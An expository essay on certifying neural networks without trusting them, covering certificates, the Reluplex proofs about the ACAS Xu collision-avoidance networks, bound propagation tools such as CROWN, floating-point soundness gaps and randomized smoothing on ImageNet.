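# Certifying a learned system while trusting less than the system does

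## What it means to certify a system while trusting less than it does

Certification, in computer science, means producing evidence for a claim about a program in a form that someone who distrusts the program can check. Such evidence is hard to produce for neural networks because nobody writes the rules that a network follows. The network acquires them during training, as internal representations of its inputs, and its answers are right only to the extent that those representations track what matters. An overseer can either trust the representations or find an argument for the network's reliability that does not depend on them. Researchers have looked for such arguments using solvers that prove theorems about networks, statistics, close study of a network's inner workings, and formal proofs that machines write and small programs check.

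### Networks and what they learn

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by its own *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In many networks that function is the ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units' outputs, called *activations*, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. A program sets the weights during training by adjusting them a little at a time over many examples, in whatever direction improves the answers.

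A pair of toy networks in lecture notes by Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows how much can hide in a few weights. Both have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The tidy one computes

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

and the untidy one computes

0.24 ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84 ReLU(1.13y − 0.1x) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07.

The tidy network always gives the larger of x and y, because its last two terms add up to y, whatever the sign of y, and ReLU(x − y) adds the difference when x is larger and nothing otherwise. This is a complete proof for infinitely many inputs. What the untidy network computes is less clear, as Bollig remarks. For (−5, −3), all three units receive negative totals, so their activations are zero and the output is 0.07 instead of −3. A tester who saw only 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93) might well conclude that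 this network also finds the larger number, at least approximately.

A *representation* is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input. In the tidy network, the unit ReLU(x − y) encodes how far x exceeds y. Large networks rarely devote one unit to one thing, so researchers describe them in terms of *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of units, that researchers take to stand for one thing, such as a dog's ear or a passage of French. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

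A network's *commitments* are whatever must be true for its learned representations to lead it to right answers. The untidy network is small enough for a reader to find one of its commitments by hand. Checking the cases in which each unit is on or off shows that, if neither input is negative, the output stays within 8 per cent of the larger number, give or take 0.07. With negative inputs, it can be badly wrong. So the network depends on its future inputs not being negative, a condition that nobody wrote down and that three good test results did not reveal. An image classifier with millions of weights will have similar commitments about lighting, backgrounds or cameras, and no one can find them by reading its weights.

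Whether the untidy network is "correct" depends on the *specification*, the exact statement of the behaviour to be certified and the inputs it covers. The network fails the specification "gives the larger of any two numbers" but satisfies "comes within 8 per cent plus 0.07 of the larger of two non-negative numbers". For many tasks, people cannot write the specification they want. Bollig points out that specifying which pictures show a dog is enormously hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. People can instead specify related properties, for instance that small changes to a picture do not change its label. A proof of that property is worth having, though a classifier that consistently calls a dog a cat may satisfy it.

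### One certified answer

Around 1960, a school mathematics contest gave entrants five minutes to factor 8051. Carl Pomerance, one of the entrants, spent too long looking for a trick and missed the problem, as he recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996). The trick is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

Suppose that an untrusted machine prints 8051 = 83 × 97. A checker who can only multiply, and has never heard of differences of squares, can confirm this by working out 83 × 97. The result is correct whether the machine used differences of squares, tried every divisor in turn, or guessed.

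The two factors are a *certificate*, which is evidence for a claim that someone who distrusts its source can check. The person or program that checks it is the *verifier*. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the certificate to establish the claim. Here, that is the verifier's multiplication and her reading of the claim. Her reading matters because the multiplication confirms only the product. To confirm that 83 and 97 are prime, she would also have to try dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the machine had printed only that some number has no factors other than 1 and itself, she would have had nothing to multiply.

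McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that complex software should routinely supply, with every output, a witness that a simple program can check. One example is deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. If the answer is yes, the program supplies the colouring, and if it is no, the program supplies a closed loop with an odd number of lines, around which the colours would have to alternate and then clash at the starting point. The user needs to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but she does not need to know the theorem that every graph without such a colouring contains an odd loop, or how the program found it.

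Checking a certificate keeps the trusted base small. McConnell and colleagues observe that verifying the program itself strictly speaking means verifying the processor, the operating system and the compiler as well. But each kind of problem needs a suitable certificate, and they describe inventing these as an art form still in development.

A verifier is worth having only if it has *soundness*, meaning that it never accepts a false claim, whatever it is given. In the theory of interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, soundness has to hold against every prover, "honest or dishonest", in the words of *iSMC* (2026), a paper on certifying the results of a hardware-checking program. Verifiers that choose their questions at random meet a slightly weaker standard, which allows a small probability of being fooled. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which applies such protocols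 to AI safety, uses one whose error probability is 2 to the power −σ for any whole number σ the designer picks; at σ = 40 that is about one in a trillion. The paper also distinguishes these proofs from "arguments", which are sound only against provers of limited computing power, so anyone who relies on an argument adds an assumption about the adversary's computing power to the trusted base.

### From an answer to a system

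The check certifies the factorisation of 8051, but not the machine that produced it. A machine that prints "83 × 97" for every number would pass the same check. The verifier would reject its answer for the next number, so the machine would do no harm, but nobody could call it reliable.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student whose language model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks and has just answered 42. The score is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct. The paper proposes training a model to give an answer and then respond to queries from a hand-written verifier, which the paper calls the "anchor of trust". The verifier's soundness holds for every input and output, but the model's ability to convince the verifier holds only on average, over inputs from a stated distribution.

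Suppose the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability β, and accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s. Then the model is right with probability at least β − s, because wrong answers contribute at most s to β. With β at 95 per cent and s at 1 per cent, at least 94 per cent of answers are right. This bound requires no inspection of the model's internals, but it holds only while the inputs come from the same distribution, and someone has to estimate β from a sample. The guarantee on each accepted answer still holds when the inputs change. If the model makes more mistakes on the new inputs, the verifier rejects more answers.

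All of this assumes that the system can supply evidence with each answer. A steering command or a diagnosis from a scan comes without such evidence, so the overseer needs a claim about the system itself, established before use, that covers inputs nobody has seen yet.

### Why a system's own word is no certificate

A system's claim to be reliable is evidence of its reliability only if reliable systems make that claim more often than unreliable ones do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells a similar argument by Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, that there is no use in asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes in either case. A network's confidence score, or its written account of its own reasoning, comes from the same weights as its answer, so whatever distorted the answer may also have distorted the score or the account.

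Tools that share the system's faults are no more trustworthy than the system itself. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) raise this problem in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, where they consider someone who checks an enormous computation by running it again. If the implementation contains a systematic error, both runs give the same wrong result. A second network trained on the same data may similarly repeat the first one's mistakes. A sparse autoencoder is also a learned system, and the labels on its features are someone's interpretation.

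An independent verifier must also be competent to make the check. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one language model argue for an answer and another accept or reject it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers nearly disappeared, and the verdicts were close to chance. The checker who multiplies 83 by 97 knows much less than a language model does, but she can make her check because it requires only multiplication.

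Philosophers do not all regard circular support as worthless. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked whether anyone can justify a claim that a source of belief is reliable while depending on that source, and was mostly optimistic. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that a witness's bare statement that he is reliable counts for nothing, while a rich body of his testimony, used critically, can help to gauge his reliability. That seems right, and it describes much of what people do when they question a language model at length. Questioning can expose a witness who contradicts himself, but it misses one who is consistently mistaken or lies carefully, so the method assumes that faults will show up as inconsistencies. It yields evidence, sometimes good evidence, but falls short of soundness. The factoring machine's output was also testimony, but it served as a certificate because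 the checker reached her verdict without relying on the machine's reliability at any step.

### Three senses of "weaker"

People often describe the ideal overseer as weaker than the system it checks, and they run together at least three meanings of the word.

An overseer may rely on fewer assumptions about the world than the system does. Suppose a network that reads X-rays has come to depend on how one hospital's scanner marks its films. An overseer trusts less than the network depends on if they can establish its accuracy without assuming that the marks will stay the same.

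An overseer may use simpler logical principles than the system does. A cautious person might accept proofs that need only elementary reasoning about whole numbers, but hesitate over proofs that use axioms about infinite sets. Hilbert tried to secure mathematics using only simpler principles of this kind.

Or an overseer may have less code and less computing power than the system it oversees. Amit and colleagues note that a verifier has to be more efficient than an honest prover, since otherwise it could do the computation itself. Babai and colleagues showed how to rewrite any formal proof, with modest extra work for whoever supplies it, so that a tiny checker can test it at random in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. (The logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300.) A single reliable PC could then monitor a group of supercomputers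 running untested hardware and unreliable software. The statement of the theorem needs special encoding too, because a checker this quick would miss a slight alteration to it and might pass a correct proof of the wrong claim. The proof kernels of modern proof assistants are also small programs, though they check every step.

A claim that an overseer trusts less than the system it certifies is incomplete unless it specifies whether the overseer relies on less code, weaker axioms, less computing power or fewer assumptions about future inputs. An overseer can have one of these advantages without the others. Babai and colleagues' checker is tiny, but the proofs it tests may use the whole of set theory, and anyone who accepts its verdict accepts those axioms. Running a program on every possible input requires only elementary logic and no assumptions about which inputs will occur, but may need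 more computing power than the program will use in its lifetime. Estimating a network's accuracy from a thousand labelled examples takes a few lines of code, but rests on the large assumption that future cases will resemble the sample.

### What to ask of a certificate

For any certificate, then, we need to know what it claims, which inputs it covers, what its user has to trust, and how much work it took. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), for example, studies small trained blocks, used with three language models, that run in a loop to answer yes-or-no questions about two people from a list of statements. It claims that each of the 23 blocks that learned the task never answers yes when the truth is no, and answers every question correctly within the number of loops it runs before the model reads it. The claim covers lists of any length, provided that the statements form no cycle and the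 question concerns two different people. Lean, a proof assistant, checked nine of the proofs, and all of them take the bits that enter the block as given. Whether the language model turns its text into the right bits still has to be measured. Some of the work was done by hand, since the researchers had to widen their argument three times after it missed blocks that they then proved correct.

The same method rejected a block that had answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly. Those tests let the block run until it settled, but it was wrong for chains of four or more statements at the loop where the model reads its answer. Testing at that loop would also have caught the fault, with less work, but no number of such tests would have covered lists of every length.

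## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked by a solver

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the position, heading and speed of another aircraft and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained neural networks that reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. These networks became a standard test case after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a solver to prove that some of their advisories are right for whole ranges of inputs.

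The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores every advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

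Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network gives an answer for every combination of distance, angle and speed, and simulation cannot rule out a wrong advisory for the infinitely many combinations between those tested.

### The search for a counterexample

A specification for such a network consists of a *precondition* on the inputs and a *postcondition* on the outputs. In one property that Katz and colleagues tested, the precondition is that the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score.

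The solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for every input that meets the precondition.

To make a complete search possible, the solver treats the network as a system of equations, with the weights as known constants and the inputs and activations as unknowns. Without the ReLUs, all the equations would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard technique from the 1940s, could solve them efficiently. Each ReLU adds a choice, because the unit is either on (passing its total through) or off (giving zero). Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", postpones these choices instead of trying every combination. It lets a unit's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, repairs the mismatch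 by adjusting the values, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the same unit has needed five repairs.

The solver does not require an interpretation of any unit. Its search would proceed the same way whether the network encoded "intruder ahead" in one unit or spread it across fifty.

### What the solver proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all of them.

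| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 failed | 23.0 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
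| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than own aircraft | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11.1 |
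| Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| Intruder far away, previous advisory "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex answered 166 of 171 questions in about ten days of running time, not counting the runs that timed out. This was a large advance on earlier dedicated tools, which had managed networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. On eight easier questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each, two leading general-purpose solvers answered none, and the best of the others answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

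In 35 networks, the check failed because "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even though the intruder was distant and slow. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification. The failure after a "weak left" advisory was a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain it. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, so the solver only confirmed it. The solver's distinctive contribution was the 130 proofs, which no amount of simulation could have supplied.

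Those proofs fall well short of showing that the aircraft will not collide. The head-on property establishes that the networks will not report a clear path when two aircraft are about to meet head-on. It doesn't establish that the turn they advise will avoid the intruder, which depends on how both aircraft move over the following seconds. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of safe regions for the lookup-table version. Researchers still treat checking the network and checking the resulting motion as separate problems. In their report on a 2026 competition for control systems that contain neural networks, Sasaki et al. distinguish the competition's "closed-loop" problems, in which the network's output affects its next input, from the "open-loop" questions about a network alone that solvers like Reluplex answer.

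### Why the search can take so long

Katz and colleagues proved that the search problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, as the factors of 8051 were. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. The search problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once. To prove that it is NP-complete, they showed how to translate a problem already known to be NP-complete into a search for a counterexample in a network.

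The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks for a choice of true and false that satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. If p, q and r are the three parts of a clause, a single ReLU can compute

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 when at least one part is true and 0 when none is. A final unit adds up the results for all n clauses. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal n. (A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that always answered such questions quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that in half a century of trying.

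This also means that it is easier to certify that a property fails than that it holds, because a counterexample is always a short certificate of failure. No known kind of certificate is always short when a property holds, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check. In the ACAS Xu runs, the solver never had to nest its splits anywhere near 300 deep.

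### Two units by hand

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show where the work goes. Let x be any number between −1 and 1, let the output be

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and suppose that we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. (In fact, y is just the size of x without its sign, so it never exceeds 1.)

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, works out a range for each unit in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(−x), so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. Interval arithmetic does not track that the two units share an input, so it allows for both reaching 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

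Splitting into cases recovers that information. If x is at least 0, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. The property holds in both cases, which proves it.

Here one split decided both units. In general, each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n undecided units can produce 2^n cases. For 300 units, that number has 91 digits.

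A third method avoids the split by using straight lines. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, which joins its two endpoints. In the same way, ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, because the lines, unlike the intervals, keep track of how each unit depends on the input.

Bounding each unit with lines is not always enough to prove a property. Suppose we want to prove that h = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.6 over the same range. Interval arithmetic gives h ≤ 1. The second unit has a minus sign, so we need a line that lies below it, and any line a(x − 0.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1 works. The best slope, a = 1/4, gives h ≤ 0.75, which is still too loose. We can then split on the first unit. If x is at least 0, that unit equals x, and the slope a = 1/2 gives h ≤ x −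 (x − 0.5) = 0.5. If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so h is 0. This one split completes the proof without splitting on the second unit.

### Bound propagation

Tools that extend the straight-line method to deep networks are called *bound propagation* tools, and the CROWN family is the best known. Suppose that a unit's incoming total z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off, so neither case needs an approximation. If zero lies between them, the unit is undecided. CROWN then encloses it between two lines:

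a z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with a between 0 and 1.

The program starts with the output, written as a weighted sum of the last layer's units. It replaces each undecided unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, which gives an expression in terms of the previous layer. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then computes the expression's largest possible value. A version called α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes a to make the result as tight as possible, as we did by choosing 1/4. LeCates and Wu (2026) report in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that this method underlies the top two tools in the last two annual competitions they cite.

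Keeping track of the inputs matters more as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced lines with intervals for some of the inner units of digit-recognising networks to save memory. The final bounds hardly changed with two layers, but with six they moved by more than 700, enough to make most guarantees vacuous.

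When the bounds don't settle a question, the leading tools split on an undecided unit and compute new bounds for each half, a procedure called *branch and bound*. The tighter bounds may prove the property outright, and even if they don't, they narrow the intervals and so decide more units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units decided all the others. Modern tools also process thousands of cases in parallel on graphics processors.

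A method that encloses each unit separately misses constraints that link units, however good its lines are. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), Shmuel and Katz added joint constraints for a few chosen units to Marabou, a widely used verifier. On robustness questions about digit classifiers, Marabou then solved 49 per cent more cases, in 17 per cent less time. These gains don't change the exponential growth in the worst case.

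### What the proof leaves on trust

A solver's proof depends on the solver's code, the arithmetic, the specification, and the match between the network the solver examined and the one that will run. It does not depend on the network's representations or on any assumption about which inputs are likely.

Katz and colleagues proved on paper that the Reluplex procedure is sound, but that does not guarantee that their program is. The program includes a modified open-source linear solver and computes in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower, the program instead measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. The researchers acknowledged that these checks raise confidence without guaranteeing soundness.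 LeCates and Wu note that state-of-the-art tools still compute in floating point, so their guarantees also hold only up to rounding and, strictly speaking, none of these tools is sound.

The network rounds as well, since the aircraft runs it with numbers of 32 bits or fewer. A solver usually proves a theorem about an ideal version that uses exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(|x| + 1), a function some networks use in place of a ReLU. In exact arithmetic, it always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so a correct proof that the exact function never decreases would not hold for the program. Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, so the same network can give different outputs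 on different hardware. The paper cites work showing that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs of safety.

Most of the trouble in the ACAS Xu study was with the specification. The solver correctly reported that 35 networks broke a rule, and people decided that the rule was wrong. A rule that was too weak would be harder to notice, because the solver would return a proof instead of a violation. The preconditions are also narrow. The head-on property covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, so proving it doesn't show what the networks do at 1,400 feet. Each proof also assumes that the five input numbers are correct, so it offers no protection against a faulty sensor.

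### Attempts to trust less

One remedy is for the solver to output its proof. For the claim that h is at most 0.6, the proof would list the two cases and, for each, the inequalities to add up. A checker would need to confirm only that the cases cover every x, that each inequality holds and that the sums are right. It could do this in exact fractions, and it wouldn't matter how the solver chose the split or the slopes. Katz and colleagues named such externally checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. The difficulty is the size of the proof, which has to account for every case that remains. Their first property took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

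Another approach is to check the rules a verifier uses to compute its bounds. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small language for writing such rules. In this language, DeepPoly, an analysis equivalent to CROWN, takes 13 lines, compared with thousands in the existing implementation. An automatic solver then checks that each rule never underestimates the range of a unit, for any network up to a fixed size. This catches mistakes in a verifier's mathematics, but users must still trust the solver and, if they run the older implementation, its code.

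In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) address the gap between the network that a verifier analyses and the one that runs. Usually, an exporter converts a program written in one framework into a standard file format, which the verifier reads. Each conversion can change something small, such as how the network fills in the missing pixels beyond the edge of an image. The verifier may then issue a valid certificate for a different network from the one that runs. TorchLean defines the network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and uses that definition both to run it and to check claims about it. The definition can use either exact numbers or an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic. Outside tools such as CROWN may propose bounds, which Lean checks against the definition before accepting them. This check removes the outside solver from the trusted base, but the fast routines that run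 on graphics processors, which the paper marks as unverified boundaries, stay in it.

The most direct approach is to verify the program that will actually run, rounding included. General-purpose software verifiers are meant to do this, so Manino and colleagues tested eight leading ones on 912 small C programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs and an incorrect one for 3 per cent, so about one in five of the verdicts it reached was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. At present, proofs about large networks apply only to idealised versions of them, and the tools for checking real programs are not yet dependable enough to serve as verifiers, even when the programs are small.

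### How large a network a solver can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026. The organisers run all the tools themselves on standard hardware, with settings that each team provides, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). This makes the comparison of speed fair, but the competition is less of a test of soundness because its networks and properties are idealised in the way described above.

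The ACAS Xu networks are now used for teaching. MathWorks has included a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, with its software since the first release of 2026. It takes users through all the VNN-COMP properties for these networks.

Manino and colleagues report that the best tools for proving robustness to small input changes can handle networks with more than a million neurons, but that going beyond a few million remains a challenge. A million neurons is over 3,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network has. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network's weights between two graphics processors to complete a proof for a large image classifier from the 2024 competition, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes. They see memory as the main practical limit. In another test, they computed bounds for a network with about a billion weights, which took 27 gigabytes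 on one processor and half that on each of two. That test measured memory use in a network with a single hidden layer, so it is weak evidence that deep networks of this size can be verified.

Language models are further from being verified than these numbers suggest. Many have hundreds of billions of weights and apply them again for every word. They also use *attention*, which multiplies activations by one another, so the two straight pieces of a ReLU no longer describe the calculation. Some tools can compute bounds for attention, and Manino and colleagues say research on language models is under way. But even an infinitely fast tool would need a specification. The ACAS Xu team could write theirs because each input was a physical quantity and an expert knew roughly what the aircraft should do. No one knows how to write "gives honest advice" as a set of inequalities on a network's outputs.

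### Local robustness

The same difficulty explains why most work in this field concerns one property, local robustness. A network is *locally robust* at an input if it gives the same answer for every input that differs from it by at most δ in each coordinate. This matters for security because attackers can often find tiny adjustments to a photograph that fool an ordinary classifier.

Local robustness is also convenient because its specification refers only to the network's own answer, so a researcher can generate a thousand specifications from a thousand photographs. The small region also leaves fewer units undecided. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one point, proving robustness took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. At another, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of up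 to 0.025 could.

Local robustness is weak evidence of reliability. A robust classifier can still be consistently wrong, and a certificate for one photograph does not apply to the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, for example, let each pixel of a handwritten digit vary by 0.02, probably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1. Two people's sevens differ by far more than that in many pixels, so a certificate for one person's seven does not cover the other's. Running the verifier on every new image would show whether a small disturbance could have changed the answer, but not whether the answer was right.

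We also cannot require robustness at every input, because any classifier that uses two labels has to switch between them somewhere, and at that boundary a tiny change in the input can change the label. Katz and colleagues therefore defined a global version that requires every score to change by no more than a fixed amount whenever two inputs differ by at most δ. To check this, the solver has to examine two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of units, and it cannot confine the search to a small region. Katz and colleagues could prove the property only for small networks. The property limits only how abruptly the scores change, and a bound on accuracy would also need a definition of the right answer for each input.

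## An image classifier certified from its outputs alone

A solver that proves local robustness has to work through a network's weights, which becomes harder as the network grows. *Randomized smoothing* gives the same kind of guarantee by running the network many times and counting its answers, so the network's size and design affect only how long each run takes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact form of the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where no other certification method had worked at full resolution.

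### Voting on noisy copies

The procedure starts with a photograph whose pixels have colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds random noise to each colour value, drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The network classifies the noisy copy, and the procedure repeats this many times with fresh noise. The *smoothed classifier* gives the answer that the network is most likely to give under this noise.

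Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer, say "dog", to a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier also answers "dog" for every image within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the photograph. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share p of its probability below that point. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for p = 0.84 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is therefore about 1.16.

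This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network's answer may still change when an attacker slightly alters the photograph. The theorem requires no assumptions about the network, whose weights could come from careless training or sabotage and whose representations could be meaningless. A bad network loses votes under noise, so its certified radius is small or nonexistent. As with any proof of local robustness, the answer may still be wrong.

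### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

Suppose an attacker shifts the photograph by a fixed change of size s. The noisy copies then form a cloud around the shifted image instead of the original. The overseer knows only that the network answers "dog" on a share p of the original cloud, and wants to know how small the share of "dog" answers could be on the shifted cloud.

The worst network gives its wrong answers at the points furthest in the direction of the attack, because wrong answers there remove the fewest votes for "dog" from the original cloud and the most from the shifted one. Its boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to the attack, with "dog" on the near side and some other answer on the far side.

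Only distance along that one direction matters. To give "dog" a share p of the original cloud, the boundary has to lie σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond the photograph. Shifting the photograph by s brings it that much closer to the boundary. "Dog" keeps its majority as long as the centre of the cloud has not reached the boundary, so s must be less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example above, the boundary is 1.16 away before the shift and 0.16 away after a shift of 1, so "dog" still gets at least 63 per cent of the votes.

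The argument also shows that nobody can improve the radius without learning more about the network. A network with exactly this flat boundary would produce the same votes, and its smoothed answer would change just beyond R.

### How many votes it takes

For a real network nobody can calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then 100,000 fresh copies to count its votes. They used the count to calculate a lower bound on p that had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high, and put that bound into the formula. If the bound was one half or less, the procedure abstained. With σ = 0.5, 99,000 votes for "dog" out of 100,000 would support a radius of about 1.14, slightly less than if p were known to be 0.99.

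The number of votes also limits the radius the overseer can claim. A network that always answers "dog" gets 100,000 votes out of 100,000, but a network with p = 0.99993 would also get that result once in a thousand attempts. The overseer can therefore claim only p ≥ 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million unanimous votes. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes took 110 seconds, so 24 million votes would take more than seven hours.

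The trusted base consists of the theorem, a short counting program, and a source of independent, normally distributed random numbers. There is also a 0.1 per cent chance of an unlucky sample, so about one in 1,000 certificates may be false.

Everyday use takes less computation because finding the winning class requires fewer votes than certifying a radius. With 100 votes, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of images. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force the procedure to abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie, although this doesn't break the guarantee.

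### Results on ImageNet

*Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that the procedure certifies to at least that radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 photographs, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
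| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

A change of size 1 could turn one colour value from black to full brightness, or move 1,000 of them by 8 steps each on the usual 0 to 255 scale. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls even without an attack.

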